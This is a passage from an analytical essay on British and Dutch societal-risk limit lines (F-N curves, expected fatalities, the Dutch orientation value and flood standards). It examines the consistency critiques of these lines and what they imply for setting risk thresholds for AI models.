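HSE also converted the line into expected fatalities, or potential loss of life (PLL), and gave inspectors two boundaries. A site with a PLL above 75,000 was in the top region, and one below 520 was broadly acceptable. These figures are probably in chances per million per year, a common unit in British risk assessment, because they are far too large to be deaths per year. If so, a PLL of 75,000 is 0.075 deaths a year, or about one every 13 years.

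Anyone can check the figures by adding up the heights of the line. A site whose curve ran exactly along the upper line would have a PLL of

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The series in brackets grows without limit, so the PLL depends on where the series stops. If it stops at 1/1,000, it sums to 7.485 and the PLL is 74,900, which HSE rounded to 75,000. The lower line, F = 0.0001/N, is a hundred times lower, so the same cut-off would give a PLL of 749. To get 520, the series has to stop at 1/100, where it sums to 5.187 and the PLL is 519. Because the cut-offs differ, the two PLL boundaries differ by a factor of 144, although HSE described the lower boundary as two orders of magnitude below the upper one.

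The minutes of the 2007 meeting support this reconstruction. UKOPA recorded that HSE's lines dropped vertically at 100 and 1,000 deaths, and that these drops were "artefacts" of the way HSE calculated its risk integrals. The cut-offs nevertheless determine where the boundaries lie.

HSE's risk integral was Hirst and Carter's weighted average with an exponent of 1.4, and the boundaries were about 500,000 and 2,000. The two lines give about 520,000 and 1,900 with the same cut-offs as before, so these figures also depend on the cut-offs. The table shows the upper boundaries that other cut-offs would have given.

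| Largest death toll counted | PLL of the upper line | Risk integral of the upper line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51,900 | 186,000 |
| 1,000 (HSE's choice) | 74,900 | 520,000 |
| 10,000 | 97,900 | 1,360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 144,000 | 8,760,000 |

A cut-off of 1,000 deaths may be reasonable for a chemical plant, because few British plants could kill more people than that. For a hazard that might kill millions, a higher cut-off would nearly double the PLL boundary and make the risk integral 17 times as large.

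Replacing the line with a total also changes which sites pass. At the invented chemical site, accidents with 50 or more deaths happen once in 10,000 years, so it meets the 2001 criterion with a factor of two to spare. It exceeds the line by 20% at 30 deaths and by a factor of two at 200, but its PLL of 31,400 is less than half the upper boundary. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years breaks the 2001 criterion but has a PLL of only 12,500. Although HSE derived the PLL boundary from the criterion, a regulator who applies only the boundary does not enforce the criterion.

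### Why HSE preferred expected fatalities

HSE's tools calculated both the risk integral and the PLL, but its guidance told inspectors to go by the PLL because recent research had questioned explicit scale aversion. O'Donnell summarises that research. A 2008 literature review found little evidence that society objects to large accidents simply because many people die at once. People did react more strongly to some types of accident, including those they dread and those that seem to warn of further dangers. They also expected more effort to prevent accidents for which a company or the government might be to blame. A 2009 report by the consultancy ERM found some support for considering scale aversion in the overall decision, but concluded that the balance of opinion was against building it into the numbers.

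This seems right, though incomplete. If dread and blame drive the reaction, an exponent on the death toll represents them poorly, because it would give the same extra weight to a chemical leak and a coach crash that each kill 30 people.

O'Donnell also mentions a practical problem he calls "salami slicing". Suppose a developer wants to build homes near a chemical works, where one possible accident would kill all 200 new residents. With an exponent of 1.4, the project adds 200^1.4, or about 1,670, times the accident's frequency to the risk integral. If the developer instead submits ten applications for 20 residents each, and the authority scores them separately, they add a total of only about 660 times the frequency. With PLL, the total is the same however the developer divides the project.

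The evidence against scale aversion is no reason to prefer the PLL to the F-N curve, because neither involves an exponent. O'Donnell compared the measures and found PLL easy to understand as a single value but hard to interpret and less informative than a curve. He found "no significant disadvantages" to F-N curves, though he records Evans and Verlander's objection that they are poor tools for making decisions. A single number more likely appealed because HSE had quick ways to estimate one.

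Operators had been reluctant to pay for full F-N curves. ARICOMAH, the cruder of HSE's two shortcuts, needs only the death toll and frequency of the worst accident. It places that accident on the graph and assumes a slope of −1 for all smaller ones. For the invented site, the line would run from 200 deaths once every 10,000 years up to one death once every 50 years. The PLL would be about 118,000, well inside the top region and nearly four times the true figure, because this site has far fewer small accidents than the assumed slope implies.

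The other shortcut, QuickFN, models the largest accidents properly and assumes the slope of −1 only for those that kill less than a tenth of the maximum. Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004), in *QuickFN*, tested it on two typical plants. At a chlorine works, five scenarios reproduced the right-hand part of a curve that had needed 51, and at a hydrogen fluoride plant, 12 scenarios were enough instead of 69. The assumed part of the curve was somewhat too low in both cases. At a plant handling flammable gas, which threatened fewer people, leaving out scenarios saved little work.

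Fowler and colleagues also report that ARICOMAH tended to overestimate the frequency of the worst accident, and did so more for larger death tolls. They didn't think this mattered for a tool that only ranked sites, but it matters more when the result is compared with a fixed boundary. HSE told inspectors to treat the values from both tools as indications of the level of risk.

### The sites above the limit and the 2007 consultation

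Between 2001 and 2004, HSE used information from the operators to make initial estimates of the societal risk around every COMAH site in Britain. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of the 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 criterion. The consultation paper that followed listed 54, and HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) gives about 55. If the estimates were right, an accident killing 50 or more people could be expected at one of these sites at least once a century.

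HSE had called such a risk intolerable, and in April 2007 it consulted the public on what to do, on behalf of several government departments. Under the proposal, HSE would require operators to consider societal risk as well as individual risk when choosing safety measures. Planning authorities would also consult HSE about large developments up to twice as far from a site as before.

The planning proposal addressed a gap in HSE's advice on new housing, which depended mainly on individual risk. HSE advised against significant housing developments where a resident's yearly chance of death would be above 10 in a million, and didn't object on safety grounds where it would be below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considered the number of new residents, among other things, but according to O'Donnell it took no account of the people who already lived in the area. A town could therefore grow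 towards a chemical works one estate at a time, and each estate could pass the test even as the number of people within reach of one accident kept rising.

By the time the consultation closed in July 2007, 94 responses had arrived. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* summarises them:

| Proposal | Answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Use societal risk in the control of major hazard sites | 76 | 97% |
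| Operators consider it when choosing safety measures | 77 | 91% |
| Planning authorities consider it in decisions on land use | 77 | 96% |
| Consider sharing the cost when new development raises the risk | 68 | 60% |

The objections concerned the details. Some respondents doubted that HSE's calculations were precise enough for decisions about individual sites. Industry thought it unfair to make operators pay when planners and developers had brought more people close to the site. Such development can shift a plant's F-N curve to the right even if nothing at the plant changes. Most respondents wanted whoever had increased the risk to pay, but they disagreed on how to arrange this. Industry also worried about falling behind competitors in the rest of Europe.

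Ministers agreed that HSE should work on putting the idea into practice. HSE set up advisory groups and began trials with three local authorities and seven major hazard sites. One method it examined was a map of expected deaths per year in each hectare, which marked further building as inadvisable where the figure was above 0.01. O'Donnell expected the new policy to begin in 2010 or 2011 if other departments agreed.

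Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, write that the government had still not decided how to bring societal risk into policy. In the guidance with the PLL figures, which they date to 2012, HSE told inspectors that its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". Operators were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until old plant needed replacing. HSE also called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high", where it had written "intolerable" in 2001.

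This is hard to reconcile with HSE's other instructions. HSE had told the same inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and that a measure "must be implemented" if it was reasonably practicable on either basis. The most natural reading is that operators had a legal duty to reduce societal risk, but HSE had chosen not to enforce it on the basis of societal risk alone. On that reading, an operator above the limit would have faced pressure from the regulator, but no order to act unless individual risk was also a problem.

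### What applies in 2026

The 2015 COMAH regulations still require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The 2001 criterion appears to be the only numerical limit on societal risk that HSE has published for these sites and not withdrawn. It is not law, but industry uses it widely. Stanley and colleagues report that companies with their own limits usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists a manual for assessing safety reports and a general page on ALARP, but no document devoted to societal risk.

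HSE has withdrawn the guidance that contained the line and the PLL boundaries. It gives no reason or date for the withdrawal in its notice, but it last updated the page on 30 January 2026. Stanley and colleagues still treated the guidance as current in 2018, so HSE must have withdrawn it between those dates. The withdrawal may have been routine, since according to HSE's *Semi permanent circulars*, internal instructions more than six years old generally move to the National Archives. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the same list includes a circular from 2010 that HSE has not marked as withdrawn. HSE has also withdrawn the companion instruction on ALARP decisions, which contained the proportion factors of 1 to 10.

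The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, a joint body of industry and regulators, has been working on a replacement guideline since September 2021. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Neilson and Nicholls, outlines the method. An operator adds up the risk from all the major accidents possible at a site, draws one F-N curve and compares it with "the HSE Criteria". If the risk is tolerable, the operator then weighs the cost of each further measure against the deaths and serious injuries it would prevent. Neilson, who heads major hazard risk assessment at HSE, and Nicholls, a consultant, also write that HSE's 2001 document was meant to explain how HSE regulates, though people often mistake it for guidance to industry.

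The guideline's status was unclear in the summer of 2026. An article in the Tank Storage Association's *Insight* (2026) says that it "has arrived", but later says that the working group was still reviewing comments and intended to publish between April and June. The article, written by contributors to the guideline, says they expect HSE to enforce it. If HSE does, operators of major hazard sites will have to compare an F-N curve with criteria that, in HSE's surviving publications, consist of a single point.

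## The Dutch line and its legal force

Dutch policy had what the British criterion lacked, a published line for every death toll from ten upwards. For a site that handles dangerous substances, such as a chemical works, the line is

F = 0.001/N²

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found this line typical of several European countries. In the Netherlands, authorities could approve a site whose curve crossed the line if they gave good reasons, so it was never a hard limit. Since January 2024, Dutch national law has not prescribed an F-N curve.

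### How strict the line is

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 4 in 10 million per year, 500 times lower than the 2 in 10,000 allowed by the criterion that HSE published in 2001. The gap widens as death tolls rise, because the Dutch line is steeper than the line HSE's inspectors drew through the 2001 point, which had a slope of −1.

| Deaths (N) | British line | Dutch line | Ratio |
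|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years | 10,000 |

The invented chemical site, which meets the British criterion, is 250 times over the Dutch line at 50 deaths.

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference. HSE called risks above its limit intolerable, whereas a Dutch authority could accept a risk above the line if it justified the decision. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people, and would happen once in 100,000 years on average, would be at 25 times the Dutch line and a twentieth of the British limit, but it might get permission in both countries.

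### From filling stations to every site

The government first drew the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), according to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy*. An advisory committee on LPG warned in 1983 against simply applying its conclusions to other industries. But in a policy paper of 1988–89, the government applied the line to industrial accidents in general, on the principle that the same effect should have the same limit, whatever the source.

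The Dutch policy almost never came into being, according to an annex to *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011) ("Safety as part of the whole"), a critical advisory report by the Dutch Expert Group Aviation Safety (DEGAS), which the transport minister had set up. The environment ministry had a letter ready that would have abolished its department for this kind of risk, but held it back after the gas disasters in Bhopal and Mexico City in 1984.

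### Why the slope is −2

The annex to DEGAS's advice finds little evidence for the usual explanation of the slope, that the public is particularly averse to large accidents. It argues that none of the literature cited for the slope had tested how people choose between accidents of different sizes. In a later experiment by Abrahamsson and Johansson, most subjects were risk-seeking about deaths. A risk-seeking person would rather take an even chance of 200 deaths or none than accept 100 deaths for certain, which suggests that each additional death matters less to them, not more. A study of floods gives the Dutch slope some support, because people worried more about rare, very damaging floods than the average yearly damage would justify. But the study concerned damage in general, not deaths specifically, and greater worry about large floods doesn't establish an exponent of 2.

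Others defend the slope on the mathematical ground that a line with a slope of −1 and no cut-off allows an infinite average death toll. According to the annex, a slope of −1.00001, which nobody could tell apart from −1, would solve that problem.

The annex also quotes an essay by De Knijff, who found four justifications offered for the slope after the fact. The slope might express the disruption of society, reflect aversion to large accidents, match how well prevention works, or allow for the greater uncertainty of small probabilities. De Knijff thought that only the last led to a squared rule, but the official document contained only the first. Deaths are also a poor measure of disruption, because the number of injuries per death varies widely. The 1978 disaster at the Los Alfaques campsite in Spain injured about as many people as it killed, while the 2001 explosion in Toulouse injured about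 300 for every death.

A more formal derivation appears in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a page from the same online textbook as *Risk Curve*. It starts from a cap on the deaths that one type of activity causes in the whole country each year:

average + k × standard deviation ≤ 100β

The standard deviation measures how far the yearly death toll typically differs from its average. A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths both average 0.01 deaths a year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. The factor k, with a proposed value of 3, sets how much weight the standard deviation gets. The policy factor β is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from, such as mountain climbing, than for risks that others impose on them.

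Suppose the country has M independent sites, and each has a yearly probability F of an accident that kills N people. If accidents are rare, the standard deviation of the national toll is about N × √(M × F), and the average is small enough to ignore. Solving for F gives

F ≤ (100β / (k√M))² / N²

The formula has a square because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the death toll but only with the square root of the frequency. With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, the constant is 0.001, and the formula reproduces the Dutch line.

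The match is weaker evidence than it seems. TU Delft gives factories a β of 0.01 for individual risk, and using that value here would make the line nine times stricter. The formula for a single site was published in 1998, about ten years after the line, so it can't be why the government chose that line.

In the formula, the frequency allowed at each site falls as the number of sites grows, so going from 1,000 sites to 2,000 would halve it. The actual line does not depend on the number of sites. If 1,000 sites were exactly on the line, the country could expect an accident with ten or more deaths about once a century.

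### A line that authorities could cross

The External Safety Decree of 2004 made the individual risk criteria legally binding. Authorities had to refuse permission for new homes, schools and similar buildings where a person's yearly chance of death from the site was above one in a million. The line for societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, got the weaker status of an orientation value, a reference against which the authority judged the calculated curve.

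An authority had to account for its decision if it approved a plan above the line or allowed the risk to rise while staying below it. The decree listed what the explanation had to cover, and courts gradually worked out what made an explanation adequate. Authorities could not change where the line was set.

Because the number of deaths is squared, new building near a site can put it well over the line. Suppose a gas tank at a filling station explodes once in a million years and would kill 30 people. The limit for 30 deaths is about once in 900,000 years, so the station is just below the line. If a new block of flats raises the number of deaths to 60, the limit drops to once in 3.6 million years, and the station exceeds it by a factor of 3.6.

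In practice, a high curve meant more work for the applicant and the authority. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*, a comparison of old and new provincial rules, every plan had to meet basic requirements, plans close to the line had to meet additional ones, and plans above it had to meet even more. If these didn't bring the risk below the line, whether the development was worth the risk became a political decision.

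### One calculation for everyone

Even a reference value needs comparable curves. Estimates for rare industrial accidents depend heavily on the model and on the analyst's judgement. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports that the position of risk contours on a map could vary by orders of magnitude for this reason. Applicants could have chosen a consultant whose estimates favoured them, and when a town compared two plants, the differences might have come from the analysts. The government therefore prescribed a single model with little room for interpretation.

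*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local authorities from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, describes how analysts calculated the curves. They had to use one of three programs (Safeti-NL, Carola or RBMII), depending on the source of the risk. Regulations and manuals specified which installations and failures to include and how to model the people nearby. The program estimated the deaths from each scenario and combined the results into a curve. For some common activities, authorities could look up standard values instead.

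The calculation includes only accidents that kill at least ten people. A site whose worst accident would kill nine people has no societal risk by this definition, however often that accident happens. So only the individual risk limit protects its neighbours.

Prescribing a calculation method makes results repeatable but not necessarily accurate. If the prescribed model overestimates every chlorine leak tenfold, it may still rank the chlorine plants correctly, but it will put some of them on the wrong side of the line. According to the annex to DEGAS's advice, Dutch industry wanted to use the results only for comparisons, but the government insisted on treating them as absolute values and got its way. The annex also notes that the calculations left out people in traffic and in nearby factories and offices, and often understated the effect of safety measures. A plant could therefore spend money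 on a real improvement and see no change in its curve. In 2010 the government's own advisory council on hazardous substances called the results "ritual calculations" that gave a false sense of safety.

Standardising a risk model is not enough when there is too little data behind it, as aviation shows. The government considered a societal risk limit for airports in 2003 but dropped it because the model was too unreliable. According to DEGAS, only 75 of about 1,600 accidents worldwide were relevant to Dutch conditions, and 66 of those had happened on or close to the runway. That left nine for estimating where an aircraft might come down on people living further away. A prescribed model of AI catastrophes would have even less data.

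### Transport routes and pipelines

Roads, railways, waterways and pipelines that carry dangerous substances had a separate line. Analysts calculated their risk per kilometre, and the orientation value for each kilometre was 0.01/N², ten times as high as for a site. A ten-kilometre stretch with every kilometre exactly on this line would have fatal accidents 100 times as often as a site exactly on the line for sites.

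The two lines are easy to confuse. The main text of DEGAS's advice compares Britain with a Dutch line of once in 10,000 years for ten deaths, but that is the value for a kilometre of transport route. It therefore understates the gap with Britain tenfold. The annex gives the correct value for sites.

### The proposals for floods

A flood in the Netherlands can kill far more people than an accident at a chemical plant. When the Dutch government began revising its flood standards, it commissioned a study of whether the criteria for industry could also work for dikes. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports the results. Its basic unit is the dike ring, an area that dikes and high ground protect from flooding.

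Detailed F-N curves existed for only three rings, so the study estimated the rest from the yearly probability of a flood and the average number of deaths if one happens. It assumed that the death toll follows an exponential distribution, in which larger tolls become steadily less likely. For the South Holland ring, this gave nearly the same average as the detailed curve. For the flood probabilities, the study assumed that every dike met the existing standards.

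The study ranked the rings by how high a line with a slope of −2 would have to be for each ring's curve just to touch it. This height is expressed as a constant C, which would be 0.001 for a chemical site on the Dutch line.

| Dike ring | Yearly flood probability | Average deaths in a flood | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | 150 |
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | 103 |
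| Island of Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | 39 |
| West Brabant | 1 in 2,800 | 452 | 39 |

No government could have applied the industrial line to these areas, since IJsselmonde would have exceeded it by a factor of 150,000. TU Delft derives a more lenient line for floods, 0.11/N², from its national cap, using 100 dike rings and a β of 0.1. IJsselmonde's C is still about 1,400 times higher than this line allows. On the study's assumptions, a flood there would kill 1,000 or more people about once in 8,400 years, whereas the lenient line allows this once in nine million years.

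One storm can also flood several rings. In 1953 the sea broke through in about 140 places across some ten of today's rings. Suppose two rings each have a flood with probability P that kills N people. If they never flood together, the country has a probability of 2P of losing N people. If they always flood together, it has a probability of P of losing 2N. The average number of deaths is the same in both cases, and so is the height relative to a line with a slope of −1. Relative to a line with a slope of −2, the joint flood is twice as bad. A regulator who judged each ring separately would miss this, as would one who judged AI models one at a time if they could all fail together.

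The curves also helped compare remedies. Stronger dikes move the whole curve down, and inner dikes that limit the flooded area move it to the left. Better evacuation lowers the average death toll but leaves the tail in place, because an evacuation can always fail.

Since 2017 the law has set a tolerable probability of failure for flood defences, rather than using the F-N line as the legal standard. TU Delft reports that the method behind these standards is to calculate a failure probability from each of three criteria (individual risk, societal risk and economic cost) and use the strictest. Engineers can design a dike to a failure probability more easily than to a death toll, much as AI developers can test a capability threshold more easily than a risk threshold.

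### The objection that benefits don't count

DEGAS mainly objects that the Dutch measure ignores what society gains from an activity. By its reasoning, five deaths a year from fireworks should count for more than five from aircraft crashing on people's homes, because aviation is more useful, but the Dutch line treats them alike. If an operator has taken every reasonable precaution and the risk is still above the line, the only way to get below it is to restrict the activity or construction near it. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* adds that a single line ignores how much it costs different industries to reduce their risk.

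This criticism is correct about the line but weaker about the decisions made under it. Authorities could consider benefits when they explained why they had allowed a plan above the line, and DEGAS concedes that they often did, though it doubts that they did so systematically. Building benefits into the line would also give every industry a reason to exaggerate the benefits it brings. A curve that shows only the harm lets the public see what it is being asked to accept before anyone argues about whether the benefits justify it.

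The annex goes further and recommends abolishing the line for single sites. It proposes assessing all the dangers in an area together, since two plants on the same estate can each meet the limit while the town next to them faces the risk from both. It also describes a small experiment on whether people care about societal risk at all. Researchers showed 50 residents of two neighbourhoods one drawing of a factory with a few houses nearby and another with many. Each house faced the same risk. Speaking as residents, four out of five called the two situations equally safe. When the researchers asked them to judge as a local politician, half said the one with fewer houses was safer. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the public sees societal risk as the government's job.

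### What changed in January 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, replaced the separate decrees for sites, pipelines and transport routes. The Act kept the limit of one in a million for individual risk. For societal risk, the government replaced the curve with attention areas, which are zones around a hazard where an accident could kill people even indoors. The idea came from both houses of parliament, according to *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government memo.

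There are three kinds of area. A fire area extends to where heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre, and an explosion area usually extends to where the pressure wave falls to 10 kilopascals. A toxic cloud area covers the places where a cloud could kill people indoors. For planning decisions, it extends at most 1.5 kilometres. In some of these areas, new buildings must meet stricter construction rules.

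The Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving says that an evaluation found the F-N curve hard for officials and citizens to relate to. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's draft decree *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), which would add toxic cloud areas along transport routes, calls it an "abstract curve" from a complex calculation. The ministry argues that planners now consider safety earlier and can choose measures that the calculation ignored, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the danger.

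Despite these advantages, an attention area shows only where an accident could kill people, not how often it might happen or how many would die. In the 2020 version of the scheme, any accident more frequent than once in a billion years could set the boundary. A tank that explodes once in 1,000 years would therefore have the same area as an identical tank that explodes once in 100 million years. The area would also be no larger with 5,000 people inside it than with 50.

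Authorities must still take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fire service factsheet, says they can use the attention areas alone, ask the applicant for a calculation, or do one themselves. Safeti-NL remains the standard program for most sites.

Whether to use the orientation value, which once applied to the whole country, is therefore now a local choice. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *GS voorstel beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023) explains that the preferred approach under the Act is qualitative, and that an authority that wants to keep calculating must decide for itself what the orientation value means. The province, which contains the port of Rotterdam, still judges the calculated risk against the orientation value under the rules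 it published in December 2023 (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2023). Municipal rules in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette for municipalities, also define an orientation value.

### Choosing a site for new reactors

The Dutch government is looking for a place to build two large nuclear reactors. *Report External Safety* (2026), by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, uses the new official maps of attention areas and individual risk contours to assess whether accidents at neighbouring industries could endanger the reactors. It covers seven candidate sites and two alternatives, in four parts of the country.

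The rating depends mainly on how much of the site these zones cover. If they cover more than half of the main area, the risk is generally "very high", and if they touch only the edges, it is "medium". Four of the nine options were rated very high, one high and four medium. At one of the medium options, near Terneuzen, the main remedy is to move the plant out of the explosion area.

This is reasonable for a first screening, and Mott MacDonald calls it an initial overview. But the firm assumes that accidents are very unlikely everywhere because the industries are well regulated, so its risk levels measure only the possible impact. A site rated "very high" could be less likely to have an accident than one rated "medium", and the attention areas would not show this. The maps also leave out flying debris, which landed as far as 610 metres away after a refinery explosion in Philadelphia in 2019.

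## Whether limit lines judge consistently and how far they extend

Britain and the Netherlands chose lines with different heights and slopes, but both tested whether the curve rises above the line at any death toll. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that the test itself can lead to unreasonable decisions and can give contradictory results when a regulator looks at the same risks in two different ways.

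### A verdict from one point

A system's score against a limit line is the largest ratio, across all death tolls, of the height of its curve to the height of the line. A score of 1 means the system is just tolerable, and a score of 2 means its curve is twice as high as the line at the worst point.

The toxic cloud alone gives the invented chemical site its score of 2 against the British line. The score would still be 2 if fires at the site became four times as frequent or stopped altogether.

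Evans and Høj explain that this amounts to a minimax rule, which ranks options only by their worst feature. Suppose a regulator is choosing between two plants and uses the line F = 1/N, which is far too lenient for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. Plant X has one possible accident, which kills 100 people once in 100 years, or one person a year on average. Its curve touches the line at 100 deaths, so it scores 1. Plant Y's curve runs 1% below the line at every death toll up to 100, so it scores 0.99. The rule therefore ranks it above Plant X, although it kills about five people a year on average.

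Høj makes the same point in *F-N Criterion lines*, using the line F = 0.01/N. A plant with a single possible accident that just touches this line has an average of 0.01 deaths a year, wherever on the line the accident lies. A plant whose curve touches the line at every death toll has an average of 0.075. Both plants just meet the criterion, though the second averages 7.5 times as many deaths. This factor comes from the same sum as HSE's upper PLL boundary, with the same cut-off of 1,000 deaths. If the line continued to 8 billion deaths, the factor would be 23.

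### How two tolerable risks produce a contradiction

Evans and Verlander's second objection is more serious and concerns consistency. They ask only that if two systems are both tolerable, both just tolerable or both intolerable, the pair should be judged the same way against a limit equal to the sum of the two separate limits.

Expected fatalities always meet these conditions, because both the averages and the limits are additive. A counterexample, again using the line 1/N, shows that limit lines can violate them.

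System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both frequencies are exactly what the line allows at those numbers of deaths, so both systems score 1.

Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, and 0.01 a year with 100 or more. The summed limit is 2/N, which allows 0.2 and 0.02. The ratios of actual to allowed frequency are 0.55 and 0.5, so the pair scores 0.55, but consistency requires a score of 1.

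The score falls because each system uses up its allowance at only one death toll. System 1 never kills 100 people, so its whole allowance at 100 deaths is unused but still counts toward the pair's limit. This can reverse a verdict. If both accidents were 1.5 times as frequent, each system would score 1.5 and be intolerable, but the pair would score 0.825 and pass.

Defenders of limit lines could reply that the conditions are too strict. They could treat a line as a set of separate limits, one for each death toll, like a factory's limits for different pollutants. Two factories that each exceed the limit for a different pollutant might comply when their emissions and limits are added together, and that would not be a contradiction. This is a good reply for a government that wants to control how often the country suffers disasters of each size. It doesn't help a regulator that uses the line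 to call a particular site intolerable, as HSE did, because buying a second site does not make the first one safer.

The gap also widens with the range of death tolls. If eight systems each just touched the line, the first at 10 deaths, the next at 100, and so on up to 100 million, together they would score about 0.14 against the sum of their eight limits. Chemical plants cover two or three of these steps, but an AI industry whose possible accidents range from a few deaths to many millions could cover all of them.

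### Limits per model and limits per company

Suppose the two systems are AI models from the same company. A regulator could apply the line to each model, apply the same line to the company as a whole, or set the company's limit at the sum of its models' limits.

| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each model against 1/N | 1 and 1 | Both just tolerable |
| Company against 1/N | 1.1 | Intolerable |
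| Company against 2/N | 0.55 | Tolerable, with room to spare |

The company gets three different verdicts on the same two models. In the second row, the company fails because accidents with ten or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, more than the 0.1 the line allows.

The two company rules also create opposite incentives. A fixed line for each unit, whether a model or a company, encourages splitting. If a whole curve is below the line, every part of it is too, so splitting can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. A company whose model scores 1.8 could release it as two products under different names, each with half the users. If each product caused half the accidents, both would score 0.9 and pass, although the public would be no safer. Summed limits encourage merging, because two curves that are each below their own lines always add up to a curve below the summed line, and two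 curves that exceed their own lines sometimes do too.

*Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes the splitting problem for passenger ships. A large ship can lose more people in one accident than a small one, so the same line is too strict for the large ship and too lenient for the small one. Owners might respond by replacing one large ship with several small ones, which could raise the total risk.

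Switching to expected fatalities would remove the contradiction, but companies could still gain by splitting a model. If each model is allowed to cause an average of one death a year, a company could replace a model that causes 1.8 with two that cause 0.9 each. A company that decides what counts as a unit can avoid any per-unit limit this way, so the limit must also apply to a total that the company can't divide.

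### Expected disutility and the case for lines as a screen

Evans and Verlander recommend that the regulator choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, which is the average harm after weighting each death toll by how bad it is. The expected disutilities of separate systems add up exactly, even if large accidents are considered disproportionately bad. If disutility is the square of the death toll, System 1 scores 0.1 × 10², or 10, and System 2 scores 0.01 × 100², or 100, so the pair scores 110 however the company arranges its models.

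This method also shows what a steep slope implies. Høj treats the slope of a line as the exponent on the death toll and values one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of −2, an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as a loss of 7 trillion francs. With a slope of −3, it would count as 7,000 trillion. The whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. On the same reasoning, a slope of −2 would put a million deaths at 70,000 years of world output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from a large accident and adding it to the calculation, instead of using an exponent to represent it.

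That advice is good for a bridge or a tunnel, where engineers can list the indirect damage. It is harder to follow for an accident that kills a million people, because nobody knows how much of the resulting disruption to count. Because the tail is heavy, the total also depends on the least reliable frequencies in the analysis, those of the largest accidents.

Limit lines are easier to defend if crossing one leads to a closer look instead of a ban. Risktec, a safety consultancy, concedes in *Societal risk criteria* that the lines have drawbacks but finds them helpful in context because they show how frequency relates to the size of an accident. Spouge and Skjong likewise recommend using the lines as guidelines for where it might be worth reducing risk. They report that many authorities have moved away from F-N criteria or don't use the ones they have.

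Koessler and colleagues reach a similar position on AI. They think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and suggest that crossing one could oblige a company to tell its board or its regulator, or to run further tests on the model. Inconsistency does much less harm when thresholds are used this way. Companies with scores of 1.1 and 0.9 would get different amounts of scrutiny, but a single point on a graph would not decide the outcome for either.

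### The two lines at a million deaths and beyond

The formula for a straight line sets no endpoint. The table extends both national lines to a million deaths and to 8 billion.

| Deaths (N) | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in a billion per year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |
| 8 billion | about 1.3 in a trillion | about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

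In the bottom row, the British line allows the death of everyone alive once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line is 80 billion times stricter here. Neither government was considering accidents this large. The British line was based on a judgement about accidents that kill 50 people, and HSE's own calculations went no higher than 1,000 deaths.

The British figures make sense as a statement of values if all lives count equally and only deaths matter. On the British line, a yearly chance of 1.3 in a trillion that everyone dies counts the same as one death a century.

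Nobody could show that an activity meets such a limit. Confirming a frequency of once in 100 million years from experience would take about 300 million years without an accident. Very low frequency limits can still be useful where experience accumulates quickly. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight-hours, and at that rate a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. Engineers can also test an aircraft's parts separately. There is no comparable way to accumulate experience of catastrophes that kill a million people.

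A calculation could produce a number that small, but the chance of a mistake in it would matter far more than the number, as it did for Developer B. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the calculation is wrong and the catastrophe would happen once in 10,000 years, that chance alone contributes a frequency of 1 in 10 billion per year. At a million deaths, this is 100,000 times the Dutch limit. It is well within the British limit, but few analysts of a new technology could honestly claim that their chance of such a mistake is only one in a million.

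So an estimate far above the extended line can be informative, even though one below it proves little. For example, an activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a million people is 10,000 times over the British line, and it would still be over the line if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

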